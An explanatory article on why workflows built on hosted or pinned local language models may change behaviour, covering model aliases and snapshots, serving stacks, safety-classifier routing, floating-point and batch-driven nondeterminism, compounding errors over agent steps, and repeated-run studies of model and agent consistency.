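# Hosted AI models, pinned local models and the reliability of workflows built on them

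## What can change while the model's name stays the same

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text one piece at a time. Companies build tools on these models to sort email, answer customers, write code or read documents. These tools depend on the model continuing to behave roughly as it does now, and how safely anyone can assume it will depends a good deal on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on someone else's machines, and users reach it over the internet. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The company behind a hosted model can alter it, send requests to a different model or withdraw it. A downloaded copy stays the same, though the software around it can still change.

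### Basic terms and an example

A model takes in and produces text as *tokens*, each of them a word or a fragment of one. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine those probabilities. *Temperature* is a setting that affects which token is picked. At zero, the software picks the most likely token, and higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, usually including a *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Programs send prompts through an API (application programming interface). An *endpoint* is the address where one provider serves one named model.

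A *prompt pipeline* is a fixed sequence of steps, at least one of which is a call to a model. For example, a company that receives its suppliers' invoices as scans might use a program to send each scan to a model. The prompt asks for the supplier, invoice number, date, line items, tax and total as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can process. Ordinary code then checks that all the fields are there and that the lines add up to the total. If they do, the program posts the invoice to the ledger. If either check fails, the invoice goes to a clerk.

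In an *agent workflow*, the model's output determines each next step, so the order isn't fixed in advance. Given the same scan and some tools, a model might look up the purchase order, search the mailbox for a credit note, choose an expense account and post the entry. The *harness* is the program around the model that supplies the system prompt, tools, memory and settings. In the pipeline, code checks the model's single output before anything reaches the ledger, whereas an agent can go wrong at any of a dozen steps, some of which act on the company's books directly.

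### The layers under the name

People who ask whether a model has changed usually mean its weights, the layer that providers promise most firmly not to change. The promise covers a *snapshot*, a model version with its own fixed name, but not an *alias*, a general name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID and that a new version gets a new ID. Willison (2025) quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, making much the same commitment for OpenAI's API, with the alias chatgpt-4o-latest as an explicit exception. Google makes a weaker commitment, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". Customers cannot inspect a hosted snapshot to check that these promises are kept.

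It has also become harder to tell a snapshot from an alias by its name, because some snapshot names no longer include a date. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6, whose name has the same format, is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists one snapshot, and its name has no date either. Aliases often move to new snapshots. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed chat-latest to a new snapshot four times between 28 May and 7 October 2026. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names.

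Consumer apps follow different rules from APIs. In August 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat but kept the name (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). It did not change the version that powers Work and its coding tool, Codex.

The provider also controls the *serving stack*, which is the hardware, numerical precision, inference software and routing that turn weights into answers. It can change this stack even when a developer has pinned a model version. Anthropic warns that infrastructure updates occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior", and tells developers that such an update is the most likely cause when a model starts to behave oddly under a stable ID.

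OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, but kept the models' names the same. The bug was in image encoding, the conversion of a picture into numbers the model can process. OpenAI did not specify whether the fault lay in the software or in the weights, but it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a company had changed its invoice-reading prompt on 23 September to compensate for misread digits, by the 26th the prompt would have contained workarounds for a fault that no longer existed.

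When a request doesn't specify a setting, such as how long the model should reason before it answers, a default applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an example from ChatGPT. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and mistakenly lowered Extended too. It lowered Standard again on 3 February and restored Extended the next day. For more than three weeks, people who had picked Extended got less reasoning than they had chosen. API developers can protect themselves by writing each setting into every request, as long as the model accepts it, but GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't accept a custom temperature.

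Safety filters run before and after the model, and can determine which model answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 runs alongside *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect requests in risky fields such as biology and hand them to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company retrained the biology classifier in August 2026, such handovers fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. A clinic that sent in lab results would have noticed a marked change in the answers, even though Fable 5 itself was not updated.

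That automatic switch is on by default in the Claude apps, but API developers have to set it up themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a refused request returns a normal response with a success status code, a stop reason of "refusal" and, if the classifier fired before any output, no content. An invoice program that checks only the status code will treat this as an answer, then find no JSON in it. Harmless designs can trigger refusals. For example, a developer might add a "reasoning" field to the JSON so that the clerk can see why the model chose an expense account. Anthropic lists such a field among the common causes of one type of refusal and recommends no fallback model for that type, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt.

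With fallback switched on, a second model can answer many other refused requests. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, and for about an hour afterwards the API may send later turns of the same conversation directly to that model. Developers have some control over the routing because they can choose the fallback models, but they can't control when a classifier fires. Anthropic says both the classifiers and the request router can change while the model ID stays the same.

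Users have more control over the harness than over any other layer, if they wrote it. In the invoice pipeline, the prompt, the list of fields and the checks are files in the company's own code, and they change only when an employee edits them. Agent builders increasingly rent this layer. In September 2026 OpenAI opened a public beta of its Agents API, a managed version of the Codex harness that handles sessions, recovery and *compaction*, the shortening of a long history so that work can continue. On 30 October OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default and warned that this might use more tokens. Developers who knew about the change could switch back to the old behaviour, but naming a model snapshot in the request would not have prevented the change.

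### Four ways to run a model

How many of these layers a team controls depends on which of four arrangements it uses. If it calls an alias or a hosted snapshot, the provider runs everything beneath the name. It can also use open weights, either on its own machines or through a *third-party host*, a company that serves a model it did not necessarily train.

Open weights on a third-party host are less fixed than open weights on a team's own machines, because the host chooses how to serve them. People often treat the two as equally fixed because the download is the same. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it described them as meant for teams running them on their own infrastructure "or with hosting providers". A host may apply *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation, and which can make answers worse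 on some prompts.

Several hosts may also serve the same model. OpenRouter passes requests on to many hosts and, according to its *Provider Routing*, chooses one for each request by default based on price, throughput, latency and reliability. OpenRouter says in its documentation that these hosts may offer the same open-weight model at different levels of quantisation, and explains how developers can filter by level. Without the filter, a team could have its first invoice read at one precision and its second at another, under the same model name.

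| Arrangement | Do the weights stay fixed? | Who controls the serving stack? | What else can change without the user's doing | Who decides when access ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | No, the provider can repoint the name | Provider | Defaults, filters, routing | Provider |
| Hosted snapshot | Yes, on the provider's word | Provider | Defaults, filters, routing | Provider |
| Open weights on a third-party host | The published file does, but the host may serve it at lower precision | Host, or several hosts behind one router | The host's defaults and filters, and which host answers | Host, though the user can take the same weights elsewhere |
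| Open weights on one's own machines | Yes, and the user can check the file | User | Nothing in the model or its serving, if the user also pins the software | User |

The bottom row describes a *pinned local model* only if the team fixes the version of the serving software as well as the weights. A routine upgrade of the inference software, or a move to new graphics cards, changes the serving stack whether the model is local or hosted.

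Running the model locally also lets developers see and control more of what it does, as an essay that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum argues at length. With a local model, developers can read the full reasoning and the *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. They can also write the opening of an answer themselves and restrict the output to any format they can define. Hosted APIs usually offer format restrictions only for JSON, and Anthropic removed the option to write an answer's opening in its Claude 4.6 models. For invoices, the log probabilities are probably the most useful of these features. If the model gives nearly equal probabilities to a 3 and an 8 in the total, the program can send that scan to the clerk. The essay concedes that providers have a reason to withhold such data, since competitors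 could use it to copy a model cheaply.

### Three problems that look alike

Someone who says "the model got worse" may be describing any of three things, and each of them calls for a different repair.

*Run-to-run variation* means different answers to an identical request when nobody has deliberately changed anything. For example, a model may read the invoice date 03/04/2026 as 3 April on one run and 4 March on the next. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation without always removing it, because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how a server groups its requests. The code posts the invoice with either date because the JSON is valid and the lines add up to the total. Even with a frozen model, the company would need a better check, perhaps against the date of the purchase order.

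*Drift* is a lasting shift in the distribution of answers to the same requests. Suppose a model that normally misreads the total on two invoices in a hundred starts misreading six. A single misread invoice can't reveal this, because the model already misread some before the shift. The company would have to run the same batch of old invoices several times and compare the error rate with one it had recorded earlier. Many teams that suspect drift have no such record. Drift differs from *silent change*, which is a change to what an endpoint serves that the provider does not tell users about. OpenAI announced its image fix in September, but the fix could still shift a customer's results. A provider might also replace a server component without telling users and cause no measurable change in results.

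*Retirement* is easy to notice. The provider shuts a version down on a set date, as OpenAI will do with its GPT-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027, and from then on every request fails and no invoices reach the ledger. Moving to a successor is harder. If the company picks GPT-6 Astra, it must remove any temperature setting from its requests and any check that uses log probabilities, which that model does not return. It must also test whether prompts tuned on the old model work on the new one. Even a team that has pinned its version for two years may have to do all of this within a week.

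### The choice in December 2026

Owning the weights would solve much of this, but nobody can download the strongest models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between hosted and open-weight models on a common index of model scores. On 3 December the hosted Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar average gap of four months, citing the research group Epoch AI. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for cybersecurity tasks.

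A few months may make little difference to the invoice company. Mozilla judges that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and reading an invoice takes a minute or two. But such task-length figures usually mark the point at which a model succeeds half the time, which is too low a success rate for accounting. The company would have to test both kinds of model on its own invoices.

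## Why the same request can get different answers, and how errors add up over many steps

Before the software picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one token's logit is d higher than another's, it is exp(d/T) times as likely to be picked. Suppose a model reading the date 03/04/2026 on an invoice gives "April" a logit one higher than "March", and every other token's logit is far lower. At a temperature of 1, the software picks April 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks April 88% of the time, and at 0.1 it picks March about once in 22,000 tries.

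At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the token with the highest logit, a rule called *greedy decoding*. The same weights and prompt should then give the same logits, and so the same token, at every step. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, tells developers on its *Temperature* help page that a temperature of 0 "will always yield the same output".

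Developers can't set the temperature to zero on some models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the provider decides how much chance goes into each answer. Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models on its Azure service, and Anthropic tells developers to leave it out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2.

### Rounding and near-ties

Even with greedy decoding, answers differ, because the logits themselves vary slightly from run to run. Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits, and round off whatever doesn't fit. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Rounding makes the order of addition matter, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

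(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

The 0.1 is lost in the first line when it is added to such a large number, but it is kept in the second because the large numbers cancel first.

The order of addition can also change a model's results when the numbers are less lopsided, because models usually work in 16-bit formats that keep very few digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Adding them in that order gives about 1.008, but adding the 1 second gives exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

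Usually none of this affects the answer, since a token whose logit leads by 5 still leads after a small rounding error. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this lead, the highest logit minus the second highest. They ran a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit formats, and 59 of the answers differed. Where the two versions first differed, the median lead was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the top two tokens were exactly tied. At comparable points in the answers that agreed, the median lead was 5.9. The amount of rounding error that had built up inside the model did not predict which answers would change, because a change depended on the error occurring at a near-tie. Near-ties are therefore also a sensitive place to look for changes in a hosted model.

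*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records one of these flips. Two runs of the same prompt on the model Qwen3-8B diverged at the 280th step, when a logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625 and two tokens swapped places in the ranking. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so the smallest possible change in the logit was enough to cause the flip.

Once two runs pick different tokens, they continue from different texts, because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again to a busy server. The two sets of answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but most drifted apart almost immediately after the first mismatch. Long answers are therefore more likely to diverge than short ones. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens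 before it answers encounters many more near-ties than one that fills in invoice fields.

### Other people's requests

A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of sums at once, but the operations a model uses to produce text almost never depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result to the last bit every time. The usual explanation for why the order of addition differs between two identical requests is that the GPU combines sums in whatever order they finish, but the lab thinks this is mostly wrong.

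The results depend on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can work through a whole sum from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then adds the subtotals. Adding a hundred numbers straight through can give a slightly different result from adding them as five subtotals of 20. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no text passes from one customer's request to another's. If every customer sent exactly the same requests at exactly the same times, they would all get the same answers again, but each customer controls only a small part of the traffic and can't see the rest.

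Other traffic affects an answer mainly, but not only, through the size of the batch. Serving software also chooses between *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the software often bases this choice on the number of tokens in the batch, and that two kernels can round the same sum differently. How the server splits the calculation also depends on how much of the prompt it has already processed and stored, so a developer who sends the same prompt twice may get different arithmetic the second time.

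Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. This example also covers only one prompt to one model, and the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of how often the substance changes. Xin and colleagues measured that more directly by running two models on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load (eight requests at a time, 64 at a time and all at once). With the standard settings, the wording changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16.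 Accuracy moved by about 0.3 percentage points because some answers became right while others became wrong, so a team that tracked only its average score would have missed nearly all of these changes.

In an agent workflow, a different answer can mean a different action. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that required a tool call. Changing only the shape of the batch altered the tool call in two of them.

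Running a model privately, one request at a time, removes the effect of other customers' requests but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Qi and colleagues repeated one prompt on an NVIDIA H100, with nothing else in the batch, and got two or three different answers. They traced the variation to the default routine for *attention*, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. When they turned that routine off, every run was identical. Thinking Machines Lab's finding that the arithmetic repeats exactly therefore has exceptions, and anyone who pins a local model for repeatability should test it on their own hardware.

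### What identical answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make each operation *batch-invariant*, so that it adds up a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, this means using one configuration for every batch size, even sizes it doesn't suit. Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 in one batch and a different number of groups in another. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, so it splits the 1,000 tokens into three full groups and one group of 232.

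With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to handle 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The slowdown also affects requests that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower code, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

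In late 2026 both programs still leave the mode off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature. The mode runs on NVIDIA GPUs from about 2020 onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. vLLM has tested it with models including OpenAI's gpt-oss and several versions of DeepSeek, but not with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026. Untested models may also work, according to vLLM.

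SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that also covers temperatures above zero by using a *seed* (42 by default), a starting number from which the software generates the same sequence of "random" choices each time. The mode supports several attention routines, but with FlashInfer, one of the most common, it can't reuse stored work when prompts begin with the same text. That could add a good deal to the cost for a company whose invoice prompts all open with the same long instructions.

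In November 2026 Xin and colleagues measured the slowdown on servers with four GPUs. The two programs' built-in modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, with some of the worst results on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The team's own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few choices that depend on the batch. However, an operator has to tune it for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for the wrong kind, it took up to four times as long as with the right ones.

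If something like Detent reaches the standard releases, speed will be a much weaker reason to leave the mode off. But Detent's answers match only on the same type and number of GPUs with the same software build. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of Thinking Machines Lab's kernels also depend on the GPU's design. In both vLLM and SGLang, the operator has to turn the mode on when starting the server. A team with a pinned local model can do that, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to do so.

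### The arithmetic of many steps

A model that gives the same answer every time to the same request can still be wrong, and small error rates add up quickly over a long job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure makes the whole job fail, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
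| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 22% |

A drop in accuracy from 99% to 97% would be easy to miss in a test of a single step. On 100 invoices, it raises the expected number of errors from one to three. Over 20 steps, it raises the failure rate from 18% to 46%.

Detecting a failed step and running it again helps if failures are independent, but not if the same inputs fail every time. If each attempt fails independently 3% of the time, both attempts fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.0009. Each step then succeeds 99.91% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds about 98% of the time, with an average of 0.6 extra calls per job. If the 3% instead consists of particular inputs that the model always gets wrong, such as invoices with an unusual column layout, the second attempt also fails and the job's success rate stays at 54%.

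Most real cases lie somewhere between failures that are equally likely on every input and failures that always occur on certain inputs. Let q be the chance that the model fails on a given input. The average chance that two attempts both fail is the mean of q², which equals the square of the mean of q plus the variance of q. If every input has the same 3% chance of failure, the variance is zero and both attempts fail 0.09% of the time. If 3% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, both attempts fail 3% of the time. A test that runs each case once estimates only the mean of q, which is 3% in both situations. To find out whether retries will help, a team has to run the same cases several times.

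The maths test by Xin and colleagues suggests that many failures are tied to the input and so repeat, though it gives only a rough idea of how often. At the lightest load, Qwen3-30B got 83 of the 1,319 problems wrong. Only 33 of its answers changed across the three loads, so at least 50 of those 83 were wrong every time. For Llama-3.1-70B, at least 54 of 70 were. Some of these repeated failures are probably due to faults in the benchmark, as both models scored more than two points higher on a corrected version. The test also used temperature zero, and at higher temperatures a second attempt would differ more from the first.

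If each step fails 3% of the time, and two thirds of those failures recur on every retry while the rest are random, one retry per step raises the 20-step job's success rate from 54% to 67%. Further retries add almost nothing.

With batch-invariant serving, retrying a failed prompt at temperature zero, or with a fixed seed, gives exactly the same wrong answer. For a retry to help, the program has to change something, such as the prompt, the model, or the seed at a temperature above zero.

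### Why drift can do more harm than random variation

The error rate a team measures before launch already includes run-to-run variation, and retries can correct many of the errors that variation causes. Drift changes the rate after launch. If an update leaves a model unable to read one supplier's invoices, all of those invoices will fail, and so will every retry. In a 20-step job that uses the same model throughout, the update can affect every step on the same day.

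Drift could instead just make scattered errors more common. Retries would still catch most of them, and the team might notice only a larger bill.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a workflow look less reliable than it is. Errors tend to cluster in the same jobs, because a problem such as a smudged scan may cause trouble at every step. If all the failures fell on the same 3% of jobs, 97% of jobs would succeed from start to finish, rather than 54%. Retries also help less when errors cluster, because a model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again.

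In an agent workflow, the steps also affect each other. An agent that looks up the wrong purchase order at step 3 keeps that order in its history, and every later step may build on the mistake. The agent may also notice that the amounts don't match and go back, which a fixed pipeline can't do unless a developer has written that check. The formula pⁿ allows for neither possibility, so a team has to run whole jobs to measure an agent's reliability and can't calculate it from separate tests of each step.

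Retries also depend on detecting the failure. If the checks catch only half of the errors in the 3% example, one retry per step raises the 20-step job's success rate to only 73%, even when all the failures are random. For example, if the model swaps the day and month on an invoice and the checks miss it, the program won't retry. Some steps also aren't safe to repeat. If an agent posts an entry to the ledger but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may post the invoice twice.

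## Repeated-run experiments on models with fixed weights

Theory explains why identical requests can produce different answers, but a team can't use it to predict how often this will happen with its own prompts. Researchers measure this by sending the same request many times, with the same weights and settings, and comparing the answers. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) reports tests of this kind done at IBM on tasks from finance, where an auditor may ask a bank to reproduce a decision months later.

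### Five models on three financial tasks

In the first task, the model answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of three American banks. A search program supplied relevant passages, always in the same order, and the model had to cite its source. In the second, it wrote a short message to a client as JSON, with a required disclaimer. In the third, it turned a plain-English question into SQL, a language for querying databases. Each of the five models ran each task 16 times at a temperature of 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs.

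Khatchadourian and Franco compared outputs by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer text. They counted outputs as identical only if the distance was zero, so a moved comma made two outputs different just as a wrong figure did. The table gives the number of identical runs out of 16, at temperature 0 and then at 0.2.

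| Model | Where it ran | Document questions | SQL | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Locally | 16, then 9 | 16, then 16 | 16, then 16 |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM's cloud | 16, then 14 | 16, then 16 | 16, then 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM's cloud | 12, then 9 | 16, then 16 | 16, then 16 |
| Mistral Medium | IBM's cloud | 9, then 4 | 16, then 16 | 14, then 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM's cloud | 2, then 2 | 2, then 5 | 2, then 2 |

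At temperature zero, the two smallest models gave identical output every time, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5% of runs on every task. Raising the temperature to 0.2 did not affect the other four models' SQL but made their answers about documents less stable. This is probably because a request such as "compute total amount across all transactions" has one obvious query, so one token is much more likely than any other at almost every step, but a model can describe a bank's main risks in many equally good ways.

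### Are smaller models more consistent?

Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that smaller models are more consistent, and recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (7–8B) for regulated work. The gap between the two ends of the table is too wide to be chance, but the models there differ in more than size. GPT-OSS-120B is the only one of the five that reasons before it answers. It is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The middle of the table doesn't follow the order of size, since Mistral Medium, which the paper lists as "40B+", repeated its output less often than the 70B Llama.

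Sixteen runs also leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% runs from 3.5% to 36%, and the intervals for the perfect scores extend down to 81%. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time would still give that answer in all 16 runs in almost one in five such experiments.

One of the two perfectly repeatable models, Granite, ran in IBM's cloud, which Khatchadourian and Franco took as evidence that repeatability carries over from local machines to hosted ones. Khatchadourian's later paper, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), undercuts this. It put Granite-3-8B in the top group, with 100% repeatable decisions, when the model ran locally, but in a group that repeated between 50% and 90% of decisions when it ran on IBM's cloud. Another model in the top group, GPT-OSS-20B, is a smaller relative of the 120B model and reasons in the same way, but it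 also ran locally. The paper grouped models by their measured repeatability, so the top group's perfect score partly results from how the group was defined.

Large models can produce identical output on repeated runs if the server is set up for it. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical answers came from a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. *CoRun* (2026) reports repeatable output from three large models. Its method controls the shape of each batch's calculations and handles 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant serving. Khatchadourian and Franco's suggestion that variation at this scale is "an emergent property of model architecture" therefore looks wrong.

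Small models can also vary at temperature zero, as Qwen3-8B did in the tests by Qi and colleagues. A Polish-language study, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), gave three small models pairs of identical tool-use tasks, and the raw output matched in only 100 of 180 pairs. Before the main runs, the researchers had checked repeatability on one simple task and found no variation, so a quick check like this can mislead a team.

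Other comparisons give no consistent ranking by size. In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025), each model looked for the faulty lines in Java programs 13 times at temperature zero. On one set of programs, a 32B Qwen model changed its answer at least once in 56% of cases, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3, a many times larger model. On a harder set, the figures were 87% for Qwen and 79% for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek gave more distinct answers per case.

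In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), also at IBM, found that larger models were more consistent, the reverse of Khatchadourian and Franco's pattern. They asked each multiple-choice question ten times and called a model consistent on it if at least nine answers agreed. At a temperature of 0.3, three general-purpose models of 7–8B were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions, and three models of roughly 50–70B on 96% to 98% or more. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, was the most consistent.

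The two IBM results can both be right, because they measure different things. Above temperature zero, a model answers consistently if it gives one answer nearly all the probability, and larger models probably do this more often on exam questions. At temperature zero, the output varies only when the top candidates are nearly tied. Pinhanez and colleagues also compared only a single letter, which leaves few chances to diverge, whereas Khatchadourian and Franco compared whole texts character by character.

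The type of model, reasoning or ordinary, has a clearer effect. Yuan and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary models of the same size at temperature zero, under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points for a 7B reasoning model and 1.7 for an ordinary 7B model. For a pair of 8B models, the figures were 4.6 and 1.9. Because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. The difference is clearer in response length, which had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens for the 7B reasoning model and 210 for the ordinary one.

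When Yuan and colleagues switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation in accuracy on those problems disappeared for all four models. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory but converts them to 32 bits for calculations. A bank choosing a model for repeatability would therefore learn more from the model's reasoning style and serving software than from its number of parameters.

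### Does an agent repeat its steps?

An agent can reach the same decision by different routes, so comparing final answers isn't enough. *Replayable Financial Agents* tests this with, for example, alerts about suspicious transactions. The agent can check a sanctions list, look up the customer and calculate a risk score, then it must escalate, investigate or dismiss the alert. Khatchadourian treats the first run as the record an auditor wants reproduced and compares every run with it:

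decision determinism = (number of runs with the same decision as run 1) / N

N is the number of runs, including the first. *Action determinism* is the same fraction for runs that called the same tools in the same order. *Signature determinism* also requires that the agent passed the same arguments (input values) to each tool.

The score depends on which run is the reference. If seven of eight runs agree but the first, used as the reference, differs, the score is one in eight. The paper's main tables for agents use a stricter measure, the share of cases in which all eight runs agree.

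The paper's headline figures cover 12 models from four providers in 74 combinations of model, task and settings, none of which involved tools. The agent trials were much smaller, with ten cases per task and eight runs per case, at a nominal temperature of zero. The table gives results out of ten. A case counts as correct if the agent's most common decision matched the benchmark's label.

| Task and model | Same decision in all 8 runs | Same tools in all 8 runs | Correct |
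|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction alerts: Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Transaction alerts: GPT-OSS-20B | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Transaction alerts: Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Transaction alerts: Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Data errors: Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Data errors: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In these trials, a model's repeatability did not indicate its accuracy. Qwen's answers never varied, but it got six of ten alerts wrong. On data errors, Sonnet was slightly more accurate but far less repeatable.

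The paper nevertheless reports a correlation of 0.45 between repeatability and faithfulness across 51 of the combinations without tools. Faithfulness here means that the claims in an answer share enough words and figures with the documents the model retrieved. A model can quote its evidence accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. At a correlation of 0.45, one measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Khatchadourian acknowledges that the type of task or the place where the model ran could explain the link.

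With a large enough sample of cases, a team can estimate the error rate of a model whose answers vary, just as it can for a consistent one. Khatchadourian therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can validate the accuracy of such a model and that banks should put repeatability first for that reason. The argument does hold when a team needs to re-create a particular decision on demand, which it can't do with a variable model.

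A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), reports that requests to Claude in an older set of runs left out the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero. If the same fault affected the agent trials above, some of Claude's variation came from ordinary random sampling.

The follow-up also tested two newer models in July 2026, running GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases at the providers' default sampling settings. This time it measured agreement as the share of runs that matched the most common result. Agreement on decisions was 95% for Terra and 94% for Sonnet. Agreement on the order of tools was 69% and 67%, and it fell to 52% and 45% when the arguments also had to match. With three runs this measure can't go below 33%, so in most cases at least one run differed in its tools, their order or their arguments.

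Some of those differences affected the information the agent had. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated each time. But on one run it searched the history of past fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while the other two searches returned a record of 50 earlier cases.

Two small local models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, repeated every decision and every tool call in the cases with usable records. Their test was easier because every case required the same four tools.

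In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input. Yagubyan scored the similarity of each pair of runs, so that two four-step runs that differ in one tool score 0.75. The average was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them, though differences in arguments do not always matter. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word.

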